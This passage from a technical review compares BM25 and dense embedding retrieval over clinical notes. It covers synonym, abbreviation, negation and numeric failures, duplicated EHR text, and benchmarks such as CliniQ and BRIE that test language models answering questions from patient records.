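Even a retriever well trained for the task misses some kinds of passage far more often than others. Much depends on how the note words what the query names. Zhao and colleagues sorted the relevant passages in CliniQ by how each one matches its query. They found that embeddings are much better than BM25 when the wording differs, but can be worse when it is identical.

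### When the note uses other words

In CliniQ, a passage that contains the query word for word is a string match. The four types of semantic match, in which the wording differs, are synonyms, abbreviations, subtypes and implications.

Synonyms include "high blood pressure" for "hypertension" and brand names for drugs. BM25 scores a passage only on the words it shares with the query, so "kidney failure" gets a small score for the query "renal failure", while "high blood pressure" gets none for "hypertension". An embedding can match such pairs if the training text used both terms in similar sentences, which is likely for common terms but less so for brand names. *DR.EHR* (Zhao, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a real discharge summary, where the query was the epilepsy drug phenytoin and the relevant passage listed an allergy to Dilantin, a brand of phenytoin. The general-domain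 retriever bge-base ranked that passage seventh, so a system that retrieves only the top five passages would have left out the allergy.

Abbreviations are harder because they are short and often ambiguous. In hospital notes, "RA" can mean rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air. BM25 matches exact words, so a passage that contains only the abbreviation scores zero for the query "rheumatoid arthritis". If a doctor searches for "RA", BM25 also returns oxygen readings from patients breathing room air. A dense retriever can use the surrounding words, so "RA, on methotrexate" should be easier for it to match correctly than "RA" in a list of diagnoses.

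Without such context, embeddings can do very badly. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) includes cosine similarities from three embedding models for pairs of medical terms. MiniLM and MPNet are general-domain models, and the version of EmbeddingGemma here had medical training:

| Pair | MiniLM | MPNet | EmbeddingGemma (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart attack" / "Myocardial infarction" | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
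| "CHF" / "Congestive heart failure" | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| "Bladder" / "Head-and-neck" | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| "Evidence of tumour" / "No evidence of tumour" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" / "No history of diabetes" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

All three models place "CHF" about as close to its full name as they place "bladder" to "head-and-neck". The medical model gives higher scores, but it does so for every pair. These single pairs illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

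A note may name a subtype of the condition in the query. Acute tubular necrosis, for example, is a form of kidney damage that causes acute renal failure. The two phrases share only the word "acute", which also occurs in the stock phrase "no acute distress". An embedding should place the two conditions near each other, since both concern sudden kidney damage. But a note of acute tubular necrosis answers a search for acute renal failure, while a note of acute renal failure doesn't establish acute tubular necrosis. Cosine similarity can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

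In an implication match, the passage never names the condition. A medication list that includes amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, suggests that the patient has hypertension, but BM25 gives the list a score of zero for "hypertension". An embedding may connect the two because they often occur together, but that is a weaker link than implication. Amlodipine also treats angina, a kind of chest pain, and a model that has learned only a loose association can't distinguish which of the two conditions a patient has. CliniQ counts an implication only if the passage almost surely indicates the condition.

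### Scores for each type of match

A discharge summary often contains several types of match for the same query, which makes it hard to score one type alone. Suppose a summary has 17 chunks and the query is "hypertension". One chunk contains the word itself, another has "HTN", a third lists amlodipine, and the other 14 are irrelevant. A good retriever would probably rank the chunk with the exact word first, but that would be scored as an error if only "HTN" counted as correct.

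Zhao and colleagues therefore removed the other relevant chunks before scoring each type. To test abbreviations in this example, they would drop the chunks that mention "hypertension" or amlodipine and have the retriever rank the remaining 15. A chunk with more than one type of match gets only one label, normally the most direct. On the sample medical students checked, GPT-4o chose the right type 99.5% of the time.

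These are the single-patient results as MRR percentages, with each type's share of all the relevance judgments:

| Match type | Share of relevant passages | BM25 | bge-base | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | 38% | 83.9 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| Synonym | 32% | 44.8 | 72.5 | 84.3 |
| Abbreviation | 4% | 38.6 | 55.2 | 71.5 |
| Subtype | 6% | 42.8 | 63.3 | 74.4 |
| Implication | 21% | 36.3 | 51.7 | 59.6 |

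BM25's scores on the semantic types are not far above those of a random ordering, which has an average MRR of 22% when one of 15 chunks is relevant and 32% when two of 16 are. Its advantage presumably comes from partly shared wording and from relevant chunks that happen to contain another of the query's words.

The three methods perform similarly on exact strings. Even here, BM25 does not reach 100, probably because many queries have several words and a chunk that repeats one or two of them can outrank the chunk that contains the whole phrase.

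NV-Embed-v2, a much larger model than bge-base, has almost no advantage over it on exact strings but scores 16 points higher on abbreviations and 12 points higher on synonyms, perhaps because it has learned more medical vocabulary. It scores only 8 points higher on implications, which are the hardest type for every method. Implications also affect the overall result more than abbreviations do, because they make up a fifth of the relevant passages.

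The mix of match types depends heavily on what the user is looking for. Exact matches make up nearly 70% of the relevant passages for drug queries but less than 10% for disease and procedure queries, so searching for the exact phrase would miss most of the relevant passages on diseases and procedures.

### One drug in a long list

When the search covers all 1,000 patients, the results for drugs reverse. Here are the multi-patient MRRs by type of query:

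| Query type | Number of queries | BM25 | bge-base | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 329 | 39.6 | 44.2 | 55.2 |
| Procedure | 365 | 32.6 | 38.2 | 48.7 |
| Drug | 552 | 88.4 | 72.5 | 69.2 |

BM25 and NV-Embed-v2 looked equally good overall at multi-patient search, but BM25 was 19 points ahead on drug queries and 16 points behind on both disease and procedure queries. A benchmark with fewer drug queries would have shown NV-Embed-v2 clearly ahead.

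Most of the drug queries are single words that appear unchanged in the notes, which is the easiest possible case for word matching. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dense retrievers struggle because drug names can be buried in long medication lists. A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose that a chunk lists $n$ drugs, that each name contributes a vector $v_i$ of length 1, and that all these vectors are at right angles. If the chunk's embedding $d$ is their average, its similarity to a query for the first drug is

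$$\cos(v_1,d)=\frac{v_1\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i}{\left\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i\right\rVert}=\frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A list of four drugs scores 0.5 against a query for any one of them, and a list of 20 scores 0.22. A chunk that discusses a different but related drug could easily score higher than that. The actual numbers will differ because real models don't simply average the words, and the vectors for similar drug names are not at right angles. BM25 avoids this problem because, in chunks of equal length, a drug's name adds the same amount to the score whether the other words are 19 more drugs or unrelated text.

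One of the real passages in *DR.EHR* fits this explanation. It records that doctors gave a patient three antibiotics, including ceftriaxone, as well as fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure. For the query "ceftriaxone", bge-base ranked the passage twelfth. Yet the similarity between the query and the word "ceftriaxone" on its own was 1.00, as it must be for identical text. The model lost the match when it compressed the whole passage into one vector. Zhao and colleagues picked examples where bge-base failed and their own model succeeded, so we can't tell from this example how often this happens.

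Some of BM25's lead in multi-patient search may come from CliniQ's incomplete labels, which probably favour word matching there. Within a single patient's summary, where the labels are more complete, BM25 scores 73.8 on drug queries and NV-Embed-v2 scores 87.1. But that setting also has far fewer chunks for the dense model to confuse, so the labels probably don't explain the whole difference between the two settings.

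Further training on clinical text can reduce this weakness in dense retrievers. DR.EHR is a version of bge-base trained further on millions of chunks of hospital notes paired with the medical terms they contain or imply. This training raised MRR on multi-patient drug queries from 72.5 to 91.0, slightly above BM25, and on exact strings within one patient from 87.4 to 97.3. The training notes came from the same hospital as CliniQ's, which probably helped. Implied findings were still the hardest type, at 67.4.

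### Findings that the patient does not have

Doctors write down what they have ruled out as well as what they have found. The line "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" contains both words of the query "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung), so BM25 counts both as matches. Many systems discard "no" along with other very common words.

Embeddings often do little better, as the tumour and diabetes pairs in the earlier table show. The medical model gave "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" a similarity of 0.97, higher than its score for "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing. This is probably a result of contrastive training. A question about an embolism and a passage that rules one out share a topic, so training does little to separate them unless developers add hard negatives that differ only by a word like "no".

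Whether a negated passage is a bad result depends on the question. If a doctor asks whether a patient has had an embolism, the language model needs the line that rules it out, but that line is a false hit for a researcher who wants a list of patients who had one. CliniQ can't measure this problem because its software marks every exact mention as relevant, whether or not "no" comes before it.

Radiology reports provide the most direct measurement on clinical text. In *QureRadEmbed*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) searched 3,419 public chest X-ray studies with 17 short queries that each named a finding. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a general-domain model, 17.1% of the top-ten results stated that the finding was absent. After the team trained the model on radiology reports, none did. The test was small, and the team works at Qure.ai, which develops radiology software. They also left out the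 instructions that Qwen's model normally receives with a query, which may have hurt the original model's score.

A second test in the same paper used MedNLI, whose sentence pairs are based on hospital notes. It measured how often a model gave a higher similarity score to a pair in which one sentence follows from the other than to a pair that contradict each other. Guessing would score 0.5. Qwen's model scored 0.665 before the radiology training and 0.888 after it. Not every contradiction in MedNLI is a simple negation, but the low score before training suggests that ordinary similarity is a poor guide to whether two clinical statements agree.

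Searches of medical literature show the same weakness. In *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues tried to find passages that contradict a given biomedical claim. Their more elaborate dense methods reached a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of only 0.023, about what a system would score if it always ranked its first correct result forty-third. *NAST* (2026) reports that every model in its test of matching medical images to text was less accurate with negated descriptions than with affirmative ones of the same meaning. In *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), training on pairs of opposite descriptions and images improved retrieval by nearly 15% for negated and mixed queries but made it slightly worse for affirmative ones. However, image search is a different task from text search, and the test had only 70 images.

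Negation is much easier to detect in the text itself. The software in *MultiCaRe-Thorax* (2026) checks the 50 characters before each mention of a disease for words such as "no" or "without". Its developers wrote 100 deliberately difficult radiology sentences, and this crude rule labelled 94 of them correctly. In the other six, the negating word was more than 50 characters away. A hospital could run a similar rule on retrieved passages, but it should probably label the negated ones and keep them, since some questions need them.

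Family history causes a similar confusion. *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification* (2025) gives examples from Spanish children's medical reports, including a father with Charcot's disease and a grandfather with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Each disease appears in the child's record, although it is the relative who has it. BM25 counts the disease name as a full match, and an embedding probably reflects the disease more strongly than the one word that identifies the relative. None of the retrieval tests above measures family history separately, so this expectation is based mainly on the results for negation. As with negation, doctors sometimes want these passages, particularly if the condition is inherited.

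### Doses, laboratory values and other details

BM25 treats a number as a word, so it can't search for values above a threshold. It can find "INR 6.1" if the query contains "6.1" and the software hasn't split the number at the decimal point. But the 5 in a search for "INR above 5" doesn't match 6.1, and it does match "apixaban 5 mg".

An embedding could represent 6.1 as more than 5, but current models mostly fail to. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), Deng, Duan and colleagues wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the wrong one gives her 5%. They also made 17 versions of the test with other number formats. Across all of these, 13 embedding models chose the right answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

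NV-Embed-v2 scored 52.1% on the original questions, 74.2% with numbers such as 0.8, and 49.1% with four-digit numbers. Deng and colleagues mention blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 as a case where such errors would matter. They tested only financial text, but their result is still a reason to doubt that a retriever can distinguish a potassium of 2.8 from one of 4.2.

The closest evidence from clinical text is about the size of abnormalities on scans. Prabhu and colleagues gave Qwen's model a description and two alternatives, one with an abnormality closer in size to the original. The model chose the closer one 52.1% of the time, and chose correctly 66.1% of the time when the difference was between left and right. Training raised accuracy on the size test to 99.8%, but a later training stage, meant to stop size from outweighing left or right, lowered it to 70.7%. A single similarity score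 has to combine every detail, so making it more sensitive to one can make it less sensitive to another.

Small details also get lost in longer texts, as ceftriaxone did. Prabhu and colleagues took full reports, switched left and right in one sentence, and compared each altered report with a correct paraphrase. Their trained model should have scored the altered report as less similar to the original than the paraphrase, but it did so for only 9.7% of the X-ray reports and 7.4% of the CT reports. In the rest, the altered report usually looked like the better match because it kept nearly all of the original wording. Comparing sentence by sentence, with a rule to pick out the abnormal findings, raised the figures to 45.2% and 63.0%. Shorter chunks might therefore help with such details, although they also remove context needed to interpret abbreviations.

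Most laboratory results and prescriptions are also in the structured part of the record, where a database query can compare numbers exactly. Retrieval from notes matters for values that exist only in free text, such as a result from another hospital or a dose a doctor changed over the phone.

### One note, four queries

An invented discharge summary brings several of these problems together. It has six passages, and each vector shows how much the passage concerns blood pressure, kidneys, blood clots and everything else:

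- History: "PMH: HTN, RA. BP 178/96 on arrival." (4, 0, 0, 3)
- Medication list: "Amlodipine, metoprolol, apixaban, methotrexate, folic acid, pantoprazole." (3, 0, 2, 6)
- Family history: "Father hypertension, mother pulmonary embolism." (3, 0, 4, 0)
- Scan: "CT chest: no evidence of pulmonary embolism." (0, 0, 5, 0)
- Hospital course: "Creatinine peaked at 3.4, acute tubular necrosis." (0, 5, 0, 0)
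- Discharge plan: "Renal diet. No acute distress, home with daughter." (0, 3, 0, 4)

The queries "hypertension" and "amlodipine" both have the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), which assumes the model has learned to associate amlodipine mainly with high blood pressure. "Acute renal failure" has the vector (0, 1, 0, 0) and "pulmonary embolism" has (0, 0, 1, 0). The BM25 scores are calculated as if all six passages were the same length.

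| Query | Most useful passage | BM25 ranks first | Dense retriever ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | History | Family history (1.30) | History (0.80) |
| Acute renal failure | Hospital course | Discharge plan (1.89) | Hospital course (1.00) |
| Amlodipine | Medication list | Medication list (1.30) | History (0.80) |
| Pulmonary embolism | Scan, which rules it out | Scan and family history tie (1.18) | Scan (1.00) |

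For the query "hypertension", BM25 retrieves only a passage about the patient's father. For "acute renal failure", it ranks the discharge plan above the diagnosis, because a diet and a stock phrase in the plan contain the words "renal" and "acute".

The dense retriever gets both of those right but fails on "amlodipine". The medication list comes third, at 0.43, behind even the father's hypertension at 0.60. Placing amlodipine close to hypertension helps a model recognise implied diagnoses, but here it makes the drug's name hard to find. Combining the two methods is an obvious response, since each finds text that the other misses.

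That would not help with "pulmonary embolism". The patient never had one, yet both methods score passages about it highest, and a search for patients with the condition would wrongly include her.

Vector search relies on the embedding model having learned that "HTN" means hypertension. One real summary in *DR.EHR* listed "HTN" in the patient's history, and the embedding model bge-base ranked that passage fifteenth for the query "hypertension".

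## Finding evidence scattered over years of notes

The discharge summaries in CliniQ had about 17 chunks each. A record built up over years can have thousands, and much of its text appears many times. Even a retriever that recognises every abbreviation can miss a relevant passage if dozens of copies of another passage rank above it.

### Copied text

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia measured copying in all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, wrote from 2015 to 2020 (*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, 2022). They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and the share approached 60% in the records with the most notes. The true share is probably higher, because the method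 can't detect paraphrases.

The share was 33% in notes from 2015 and 54% in notes from 2020. Some of that rise may come from the study's design, since a note from 2015 had few earlier notes in the dataset to match.

Staff have good reasons to copy text from earlier notes. A hospital doctor has to write a complete progress note every day, and pasting yesterday's text keeps important facts where colleagues will see them. Notes about single events contain less copied text, but they spread information across more notes. A telephone note at Penn had 42 new words on average, so a reader would need about 12 of them to find 500, while one hospital admission note had 798.

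Templates add more repetition. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which the note writers had written only 18% of the text themselves and copied 46%. The other 36% came from templates.

Copying can push a needed passage out of the top-k under both search methods. The invented record of the woman on warfarin had 200 chunks, three of which contained "warfarin". Suppose staff had pasted the line "AF on warfarin, INR goal 2–3" into 57 of the others. "Warfarin" would then appear in 60 chunks, and its BM25 IDF would fall from 4.03 to $\ln(140.5/60.5)=0.84$, while that of "stopped" would stay at 2.90. The note about stopping simvastatin would therefore outrank the cardiology letter about a bleed on warfarin, by 2.90 to 0.84.

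The dense retriever has a different problem, because it can rank the copies of the pasted line above the note about Bactrim. If the 57 chunks contain little besides that line, each has roughly the vector (5, 0, 0) and a similarity of 0.80 to the doctor's question. The note's similarity is only 0.48, so it drops from sixth place to sixty-third, and even a system that retrieves 50 chunks would miss it. In a real record, the text around the pasted line would vary, so some of the copies would rank lower.

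Copying does make the repeated facts easier to find, so the facts most at risk are the ones that nobody copied.

One response is to remove the copies before indexing. In their note-bloat study, Cahoon and colleagues introduced TRACE, software that uses the EHR's logs of templates and copying to find repeated text. It deletes the template text and keeps only the first instance of each copied passage. Where there are no logs, it looks for repeated sentences and paragraphs.

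TRACE, which keeps only the first instance of repeated passages, removed 47.3% of the text in the records of 1,000 Stanford patients, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. Language models extracted facts from the shortened notes about as well as from the full ones, with average F1 changing by −0.009 to +0.004. (F1 combines the share of correct items that a system finds with the share of its items that are correct.) The researchers tested extraction and prediction, not search, so the effect on retrieval is uncertain. Removing repeats also removes evidence of whether a diagnosis is current, since one that doctors repeated last month is more likely to be current than one they last mentioned ten years ago.

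### Old findings and current ones

The woman stopped taking warfarin in March 2023. If a doctor pastes part of an old note into a new one in 2025, the line "AF on warfarin" may come with it, giving a false statement a recent date. BM25 and cosine similarity don't account for time, so the line ranks as highly as it did when it was true.

*Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* describes staff copying details that may be out of date, such as a patient's symptoms or physical examination findings. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copying can spread an error until there are too many copies to correct.

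Questions about the latest event are also hard because a query like "most recent bone marrow biopsy" resembles every biopsy report in the record. If a search returns the reports from 2019 and 2021 but misses the one from 2024, the language model will probably present the 2021 result as the latest, because its input contains no sign of a later one.

Cutting notes into chunks can also remove the information needed to answer such questions. A note usually has its date at the top and headings such as "Family history" above each part. A chunk from the middle may have neither, so "INR 6.1" could be from last week or from 2023, and "pulmonary embolism" could be the patient's or the mother's. The Stanford benchmark attaches the note's title and date to each chunk, but this solves only part of the problem, because a note from 2026 may describe a bleed from 2023, and the title doesn't show which section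 a chunk came from.

Chunking can also separate a cause from its effect. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that retrieval may break the temporal links between events. In the warfarin example, the antibiotic matters because it came five days before the admission. A system that retrieves "started Bactrim" and "INR 6.1" without dates can't establish that order.

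### Answers that need several facts

Suppose an answer needs $n$ facts and the search finds each one independently with probability $p$. The chance of finding them all is

$$P(\text{all found})=p^n$$

For five facts with a probability of 0.9 each, this is $0.9^5=0.59$. The system finds 90% of the facts on average, yet 41% of its answers lack at least one. The chance falls quickly as the number of facts grows:

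| Chance of finding each fact | 1 fact | 5 facts | 10 facts | 21 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 81% |

In the Stanford benchmark, the median answer rests on five facts and the longest on 21.

In real searches, finding one fact is not independent of finding another. If the five facts sit in just two notes, and the search independently finds each note with probability 0.9, the chance of a complete answer rises to $0.9^2=0.81$. Copies help less than one might expect because identical chunks get identical scores, so a search that misses one will often miss the others.

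Facts from different encounters are also harder to find with a single query. If two needed passages have embeddings at right angles, no query can have a cosine similarity above $1/\sqrt{2}=0.71$ to both. For $n$ passages all at right angles to each other, the limit is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.45 for five. A useless passage that closely matches one part of the question can score well above that limit.

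### What BRIE measured

Each question in the Stanford benchmark, BRIE, is tied to one hospital admission, and the system may use only notes written before that admission. Cahoon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract dated facts from 63,878 notes, remove the duplicates, and write questions and answers based on the remaining facts. They also gave the model the doctor's admission note to help it choose relevant questions, but the note could not serve as evidence.

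Two physicians reviewed each of 675 questions. The final set has 508 clinically relevant questions, each with an answer that at least one reviewer considered complete and correct. Both reviewers accepted the answer for only 308. The researchers looked at 50 of the disagreements and found that most were about how much detail to include. Of the 508 questions, 276 need a single source and 232 need evidence from several encounters.

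The team tested nine language models and five ways of supplying the record:

- **Recent** fills the model's context window with the newest notes.
- **Recent-180K** does the same but stops at 180,000 tokens.
- **BM25** supplies the 50 chunks that rank highest by word matching.
- **Dense** supplies the 50 chunks that rank highest by similarity, using a model called Octen-Embedding-8B. The team chose it because it led a public ranking of retrievers on healthcare tasks.
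- **Agentic** lets the model search the notes repeatedly. Only the two Claude models used this method.

The text of the paper gives a range of 0.28 to 0.78 for fact recall, but its full table of results runs from 0.43 to 0.80. These are figures from that table for six of the nine models:

| Model | Recent | Recent-180K | BM25 | Dense | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
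| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | – |

Even the best combination left out a fifth of the facts. Dense retrieval matched or beat Recent for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it scored 0.01 lower, well within the margin of error. It used 69% fewer tokens on average and, at Claude Opus 4.7's prices, would cut the cost of running the whole benchmark by 86%.

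Dense retrieval improved accuracy only slightly for most models. It raised the average recall of the nine models from 0.70 to 0.74, but the gain was only 0.02 without Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its advantage over BM25, which matches words, was more consistent, at 0.08 to 0.12 for every model. This fits the CliniQ results for single patients, where word matching also did worst.

Two cases show what a good search can add. One patient with a history of myelofibrosis, a bone marrow disease, had a recent biopsy showing normal marrow function. Claude Opus 4.7 found the report with dense retrieval, but when given the newest notes instead, it contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed. For another patient, who had a kidney infection, the answer based on dense retrieval identified the bacterium behind the previous urinary infection and the antibiotics that worked against it. The answer based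 on the newest notes mixed up separate admissions and missed the culture report. According to Cahoon and colleagues, the evidence in these cases was in the model's input, but repeated text and unclear dates made it hard to pick out.

### Questions that span encounters

Every method had lower recall on questions that needed evidence from several encounters. The average drop was 0.10 for Recent-180K, 0.12 for Recent, 0.13 for dense retrieval, 0.14 for BM25 and 0.20 for the agent.

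These drops mean that individual facts are harder to find or more likely to be left out, not simply that the answers are longer. Fact recall is the share of needed facts, so answers that need ten facts would score the same on average as answers that need two if each fact were equally easy to find. Lower recall also makes complete answers much rarer. If recall fell from 0.80 to 0.67 and the facts were independent, the chance of including all the facts in a five-fact answer would fall from 33% to 14%.

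One question was about earlier rashes in a patient who had received a stem cell transplant. Given the newest notes, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 all left out which treatments had worked and that the patient's chronic rash depended on the dose of ponatinib, a leukaemia drug. Another question was about a history of pancreatitis. Gemini 2.5 Pro found two episodes linked to alcohol but omitted two later admissions in which the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal.

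Old evidence is a problem mainly for systems that read the newest notes, unlike evidence from several encounters, which is a problem for all of them. In 63 questions, at least one fact used as evidence was last mentioned more than 180,000 tokens before the admission. On these questions, recall fell by 0.16 for Recent and 0.25 for Recent-180K, because the evidence often lay outside the input. It didn't fall significantly for the other three methods.

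### Omissions and invented facts

The models seldom made things up. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in their answers had support somewhere in the patient's notes. Cahoon and colleagues conclude that the main failure is omission, which is harder for a doctor to notice than a false statement.

However, the check counted a fact as faithful if software found support for it in at least one note. "The patient takes warfarin" could presumably pass because somebody had pasted an old line into a newer note, even if the patient had since stopped taking it. The result is good evidence that models rarely invent facts about a patient, but weaker evidence that the facts they report are current.

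BRIE also doesn't show how many omissions the retriever caused, because it scores only the final answer. The search may have missed the passage, or the language model may have received it and left it out. The Recent-180K results suggest that models often leave out evidence they were given. For 445 of the 508 questions, all the evidence lay within the last 180,000 tokens. A model that answered these perfectly and got the rest wrong would have scored about 0.88, but the best score under this method was 0.77.

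Some apparent omissions reflect different interpretations of the question. The researchers took 100 questions and had Gemini write alternative answers, such as ones that covered a different period or gave less detail. Physicians accepted at least one alternative for 87 of the questions. Scoring each response against the accepted answer it matched best raised fact recall by 0.12. This figure is optimistic because taking the best of several scores can only raise the average. Even so, many omissions remained, and the same systems ranked best and worst.

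Longer answers may also score higher. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, but under the Recent method only about 43% of the facts in its answers were in the reference answer, compared with 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the extra material was true, but a doctor would have to read it.

Newer models than these are now public, and they may well leave out fewer of the facts they receive.

### Reading more of the record instead

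Some models now accept a million tokens of context, so it is reasonable to ask whether hospitals need retrieval at all. Giving the model the whole record avoids ranking errors, and this is already possible for many patients. The median record at Penn had only 4,285 words, although the longest had 6.6 million. The 68 Stanford patients had unusually long records because BRIE only included people with at least 100 notes.

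A comparison from the University of Wisconsin suggests that the answer depends on the task. Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, used real hospital stays, 200 for each of three tasks. The models had to list the scans a patient had, reconstruct which antibiotics the patient took and when, and identify the main diagnoses. The retriever used chunks of 128 tokens, so 60 chunks came to about 8,000 tokens. These are the results for OpenAI's o4-mini, as percentages:

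| Task | 60 retrieved chunks | Newest 8,000 tokens | Newest 64,000 tokens | Newest 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans (F1) | 73.5 | 22.2 | 68.2 | 77.0 |
| Antibiotic dates (overlap) | 58.6 | 55.3 | 66.0 | 61.1 |
| Main diagnoses (F1) | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 41.3 |

Retrieval helped most with scans. Patients have scans throughout a stay, so the last few notes mention only some of them, and a query that lists the types of scan easily finds the rest. On diagnoses, retrieval did slightly worse than reading the same amount of recent text, perhaps because late notes already repeat the patient's main problems. Diagnosis scores barely changed with the method, and Myers and colleagues suspect that the task or its scoring limited how high they could go.

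For antibiotics, o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini did better with 64,000 tokens than with 128,000, while DeepSeek-R1 improved very slightly with more text. An error analysis on this task found that the top 20 chunks lacked useful information for 32% of the medications in the reference lists. For 22% of the medications, the notes themselves did not contain the full answer, often because the patient had come from another hospital.

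The three models are old now, and each test covered a single hospital stay, with a mean length of 74,000 to 108,000 tokens depending on the task. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on models that read the whole record. The researchers wrote 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies and gave them to 17 models. In one condition the models received only the relevant evidence, and in another they received the whole record up to the decision, which averaged about 31,000 tokens.

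All 17 models did worse when given the whole record than when given the relevant evidence directly, by between 8 and 23 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. The whole record contained the evidence, and an average record fitted easily in every model's context window, so most of this loss came from failing to pick out or use the evidence. Accuracy also fell as records grew longer. Most of the 17 were small or fast models, and the most capable models might lose less. Better retrieval would not fix all the errors, because Gemini 3 Flash got about a fifth of the questions wrong even with the evidence supplied.

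Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, found a much larger advantage for retrieval, but most of it came from one model, Mistral 7B, which usually failed to produce any valid answer when given the full history. Their test used synthetic conversations between doctors and patients, based on real hospital records and averaging 35,000 tokens per patient. On questions that the history could answer, four small models averaged 61.9% with 7,000 tokens of retrieved text and 44.8% with the full history. Without Mistral 7B, the averages are 60.0% and 57.4%.

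Reading only the newest text did far worse in that study. With Qwen3 8B, accuracy fell from 84% when the evidence was in the last few encounters to 36% when it was more than 20 encounters back.

Longer windows therefore weaken the case for retrieval but don't eliminate it. If a patient has a short record and the language model is strong, giving the model the whole record is simple and probably about as accurate. For a patient with hundreds of notes, retrieval costs much less to run and can reach evidence that would not fit in the window. A hospital could reasonably choose between the two methods based on the length of each record.

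### Searching in several steps

An agent should in principle suit questions that span encounters, but in BRIE it did worse than dense retrieval with both Claude models.

The agent's tools probably explain much of this. It could filter notes by keyword, type and date, open a note in full, or summarise several notes. It had no embedding search, so it had to guess the words that the notes used. For each match it saw the note's type, date and first 100 characters, which may look much the same across notes in a record full of copies. Opus stopped after about four steps on average, and the agents read roughly 25,000 tokens per question, half as many as dense retrieval supplied. BRIE's results are evidence against this agent but provide little evidence about one with a better search tool.

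A study from Munich found the opposite result. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested four methods on 469 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors often treat for many years. Oncologists had agreed on the answers beforehand. All four methods used the same language model, gpt-oss-120b:

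| Method | Agreement with the oncologists |
|---|---|
| One dense search | 71.5% |
| Repeated searches, combining BM25 and embeddings | 75.4% |
| Newest documents and laboratory values until the window was full | 75.8% |
| Agent | 79.6% |

The agent scored 1.0 point higher than filling the context window on simple look-ups, but 9.4 points higher on questions that required applying clinical criteria to several documents. Its lead grew to 13.5 points for the longest records, though that group had only ten patients.

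Better searching may not be the main reason for the gain. The agent had a library of written instructions for answering different types of question. When Moll and colleagues removed the library, agreement fell to 76.6%, close to the result for filling the window. Removing any other part they tested, including the filters by document type and date, lowered agreement by at most 0.4 points. The instructions presumably suited the types of question in the test, so the gain might be smaller for questions nobody had anticipated. The agent still kept its lead on 89 questions about American patients without any changes.

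Other results favour agents when the evidence is spread out. In ObGynLongBench, an agent that first worked out what the decision depended on and then searched for it did better than the other methods of using the record. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) compared agents that searched an artificial record with agents that received the full chart at the start. When the task was to list diagnoses from many encounters, searching raised scores by 0.10 to 0.18 for all three models. On the other tasks, the difference was often no more than 0.03 either way. Failed sessions accumulated an average of 145,000 input tokens, compared with 60,000 for successful ones, although harder cases would probably lead to longer searches anyway.

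## Why results change from one clinical dataset to another

Results for record search often conflict. BM25 beat the embedding model NV-Embed-v2 by 19 points on CliniQ when the queries were drug names and the search covered all patients, but it lost to dense retrieval with every language model in the Stanford benchmark. The retrievers are only part of the reason, because scores also depend on which documents the researchers searched, how they wrote the queries and how they decided which passages were relevant.

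### Mikkelsen's 294 conditions

Mikkelsen set out to measure how much the documents and queries matter compared with the choice of model. The benchmark has three collections of 500 documents each: dictated notes from 40 medical specialties, published case reports, and synthetic notes written by a small language model, Mistral 7B.

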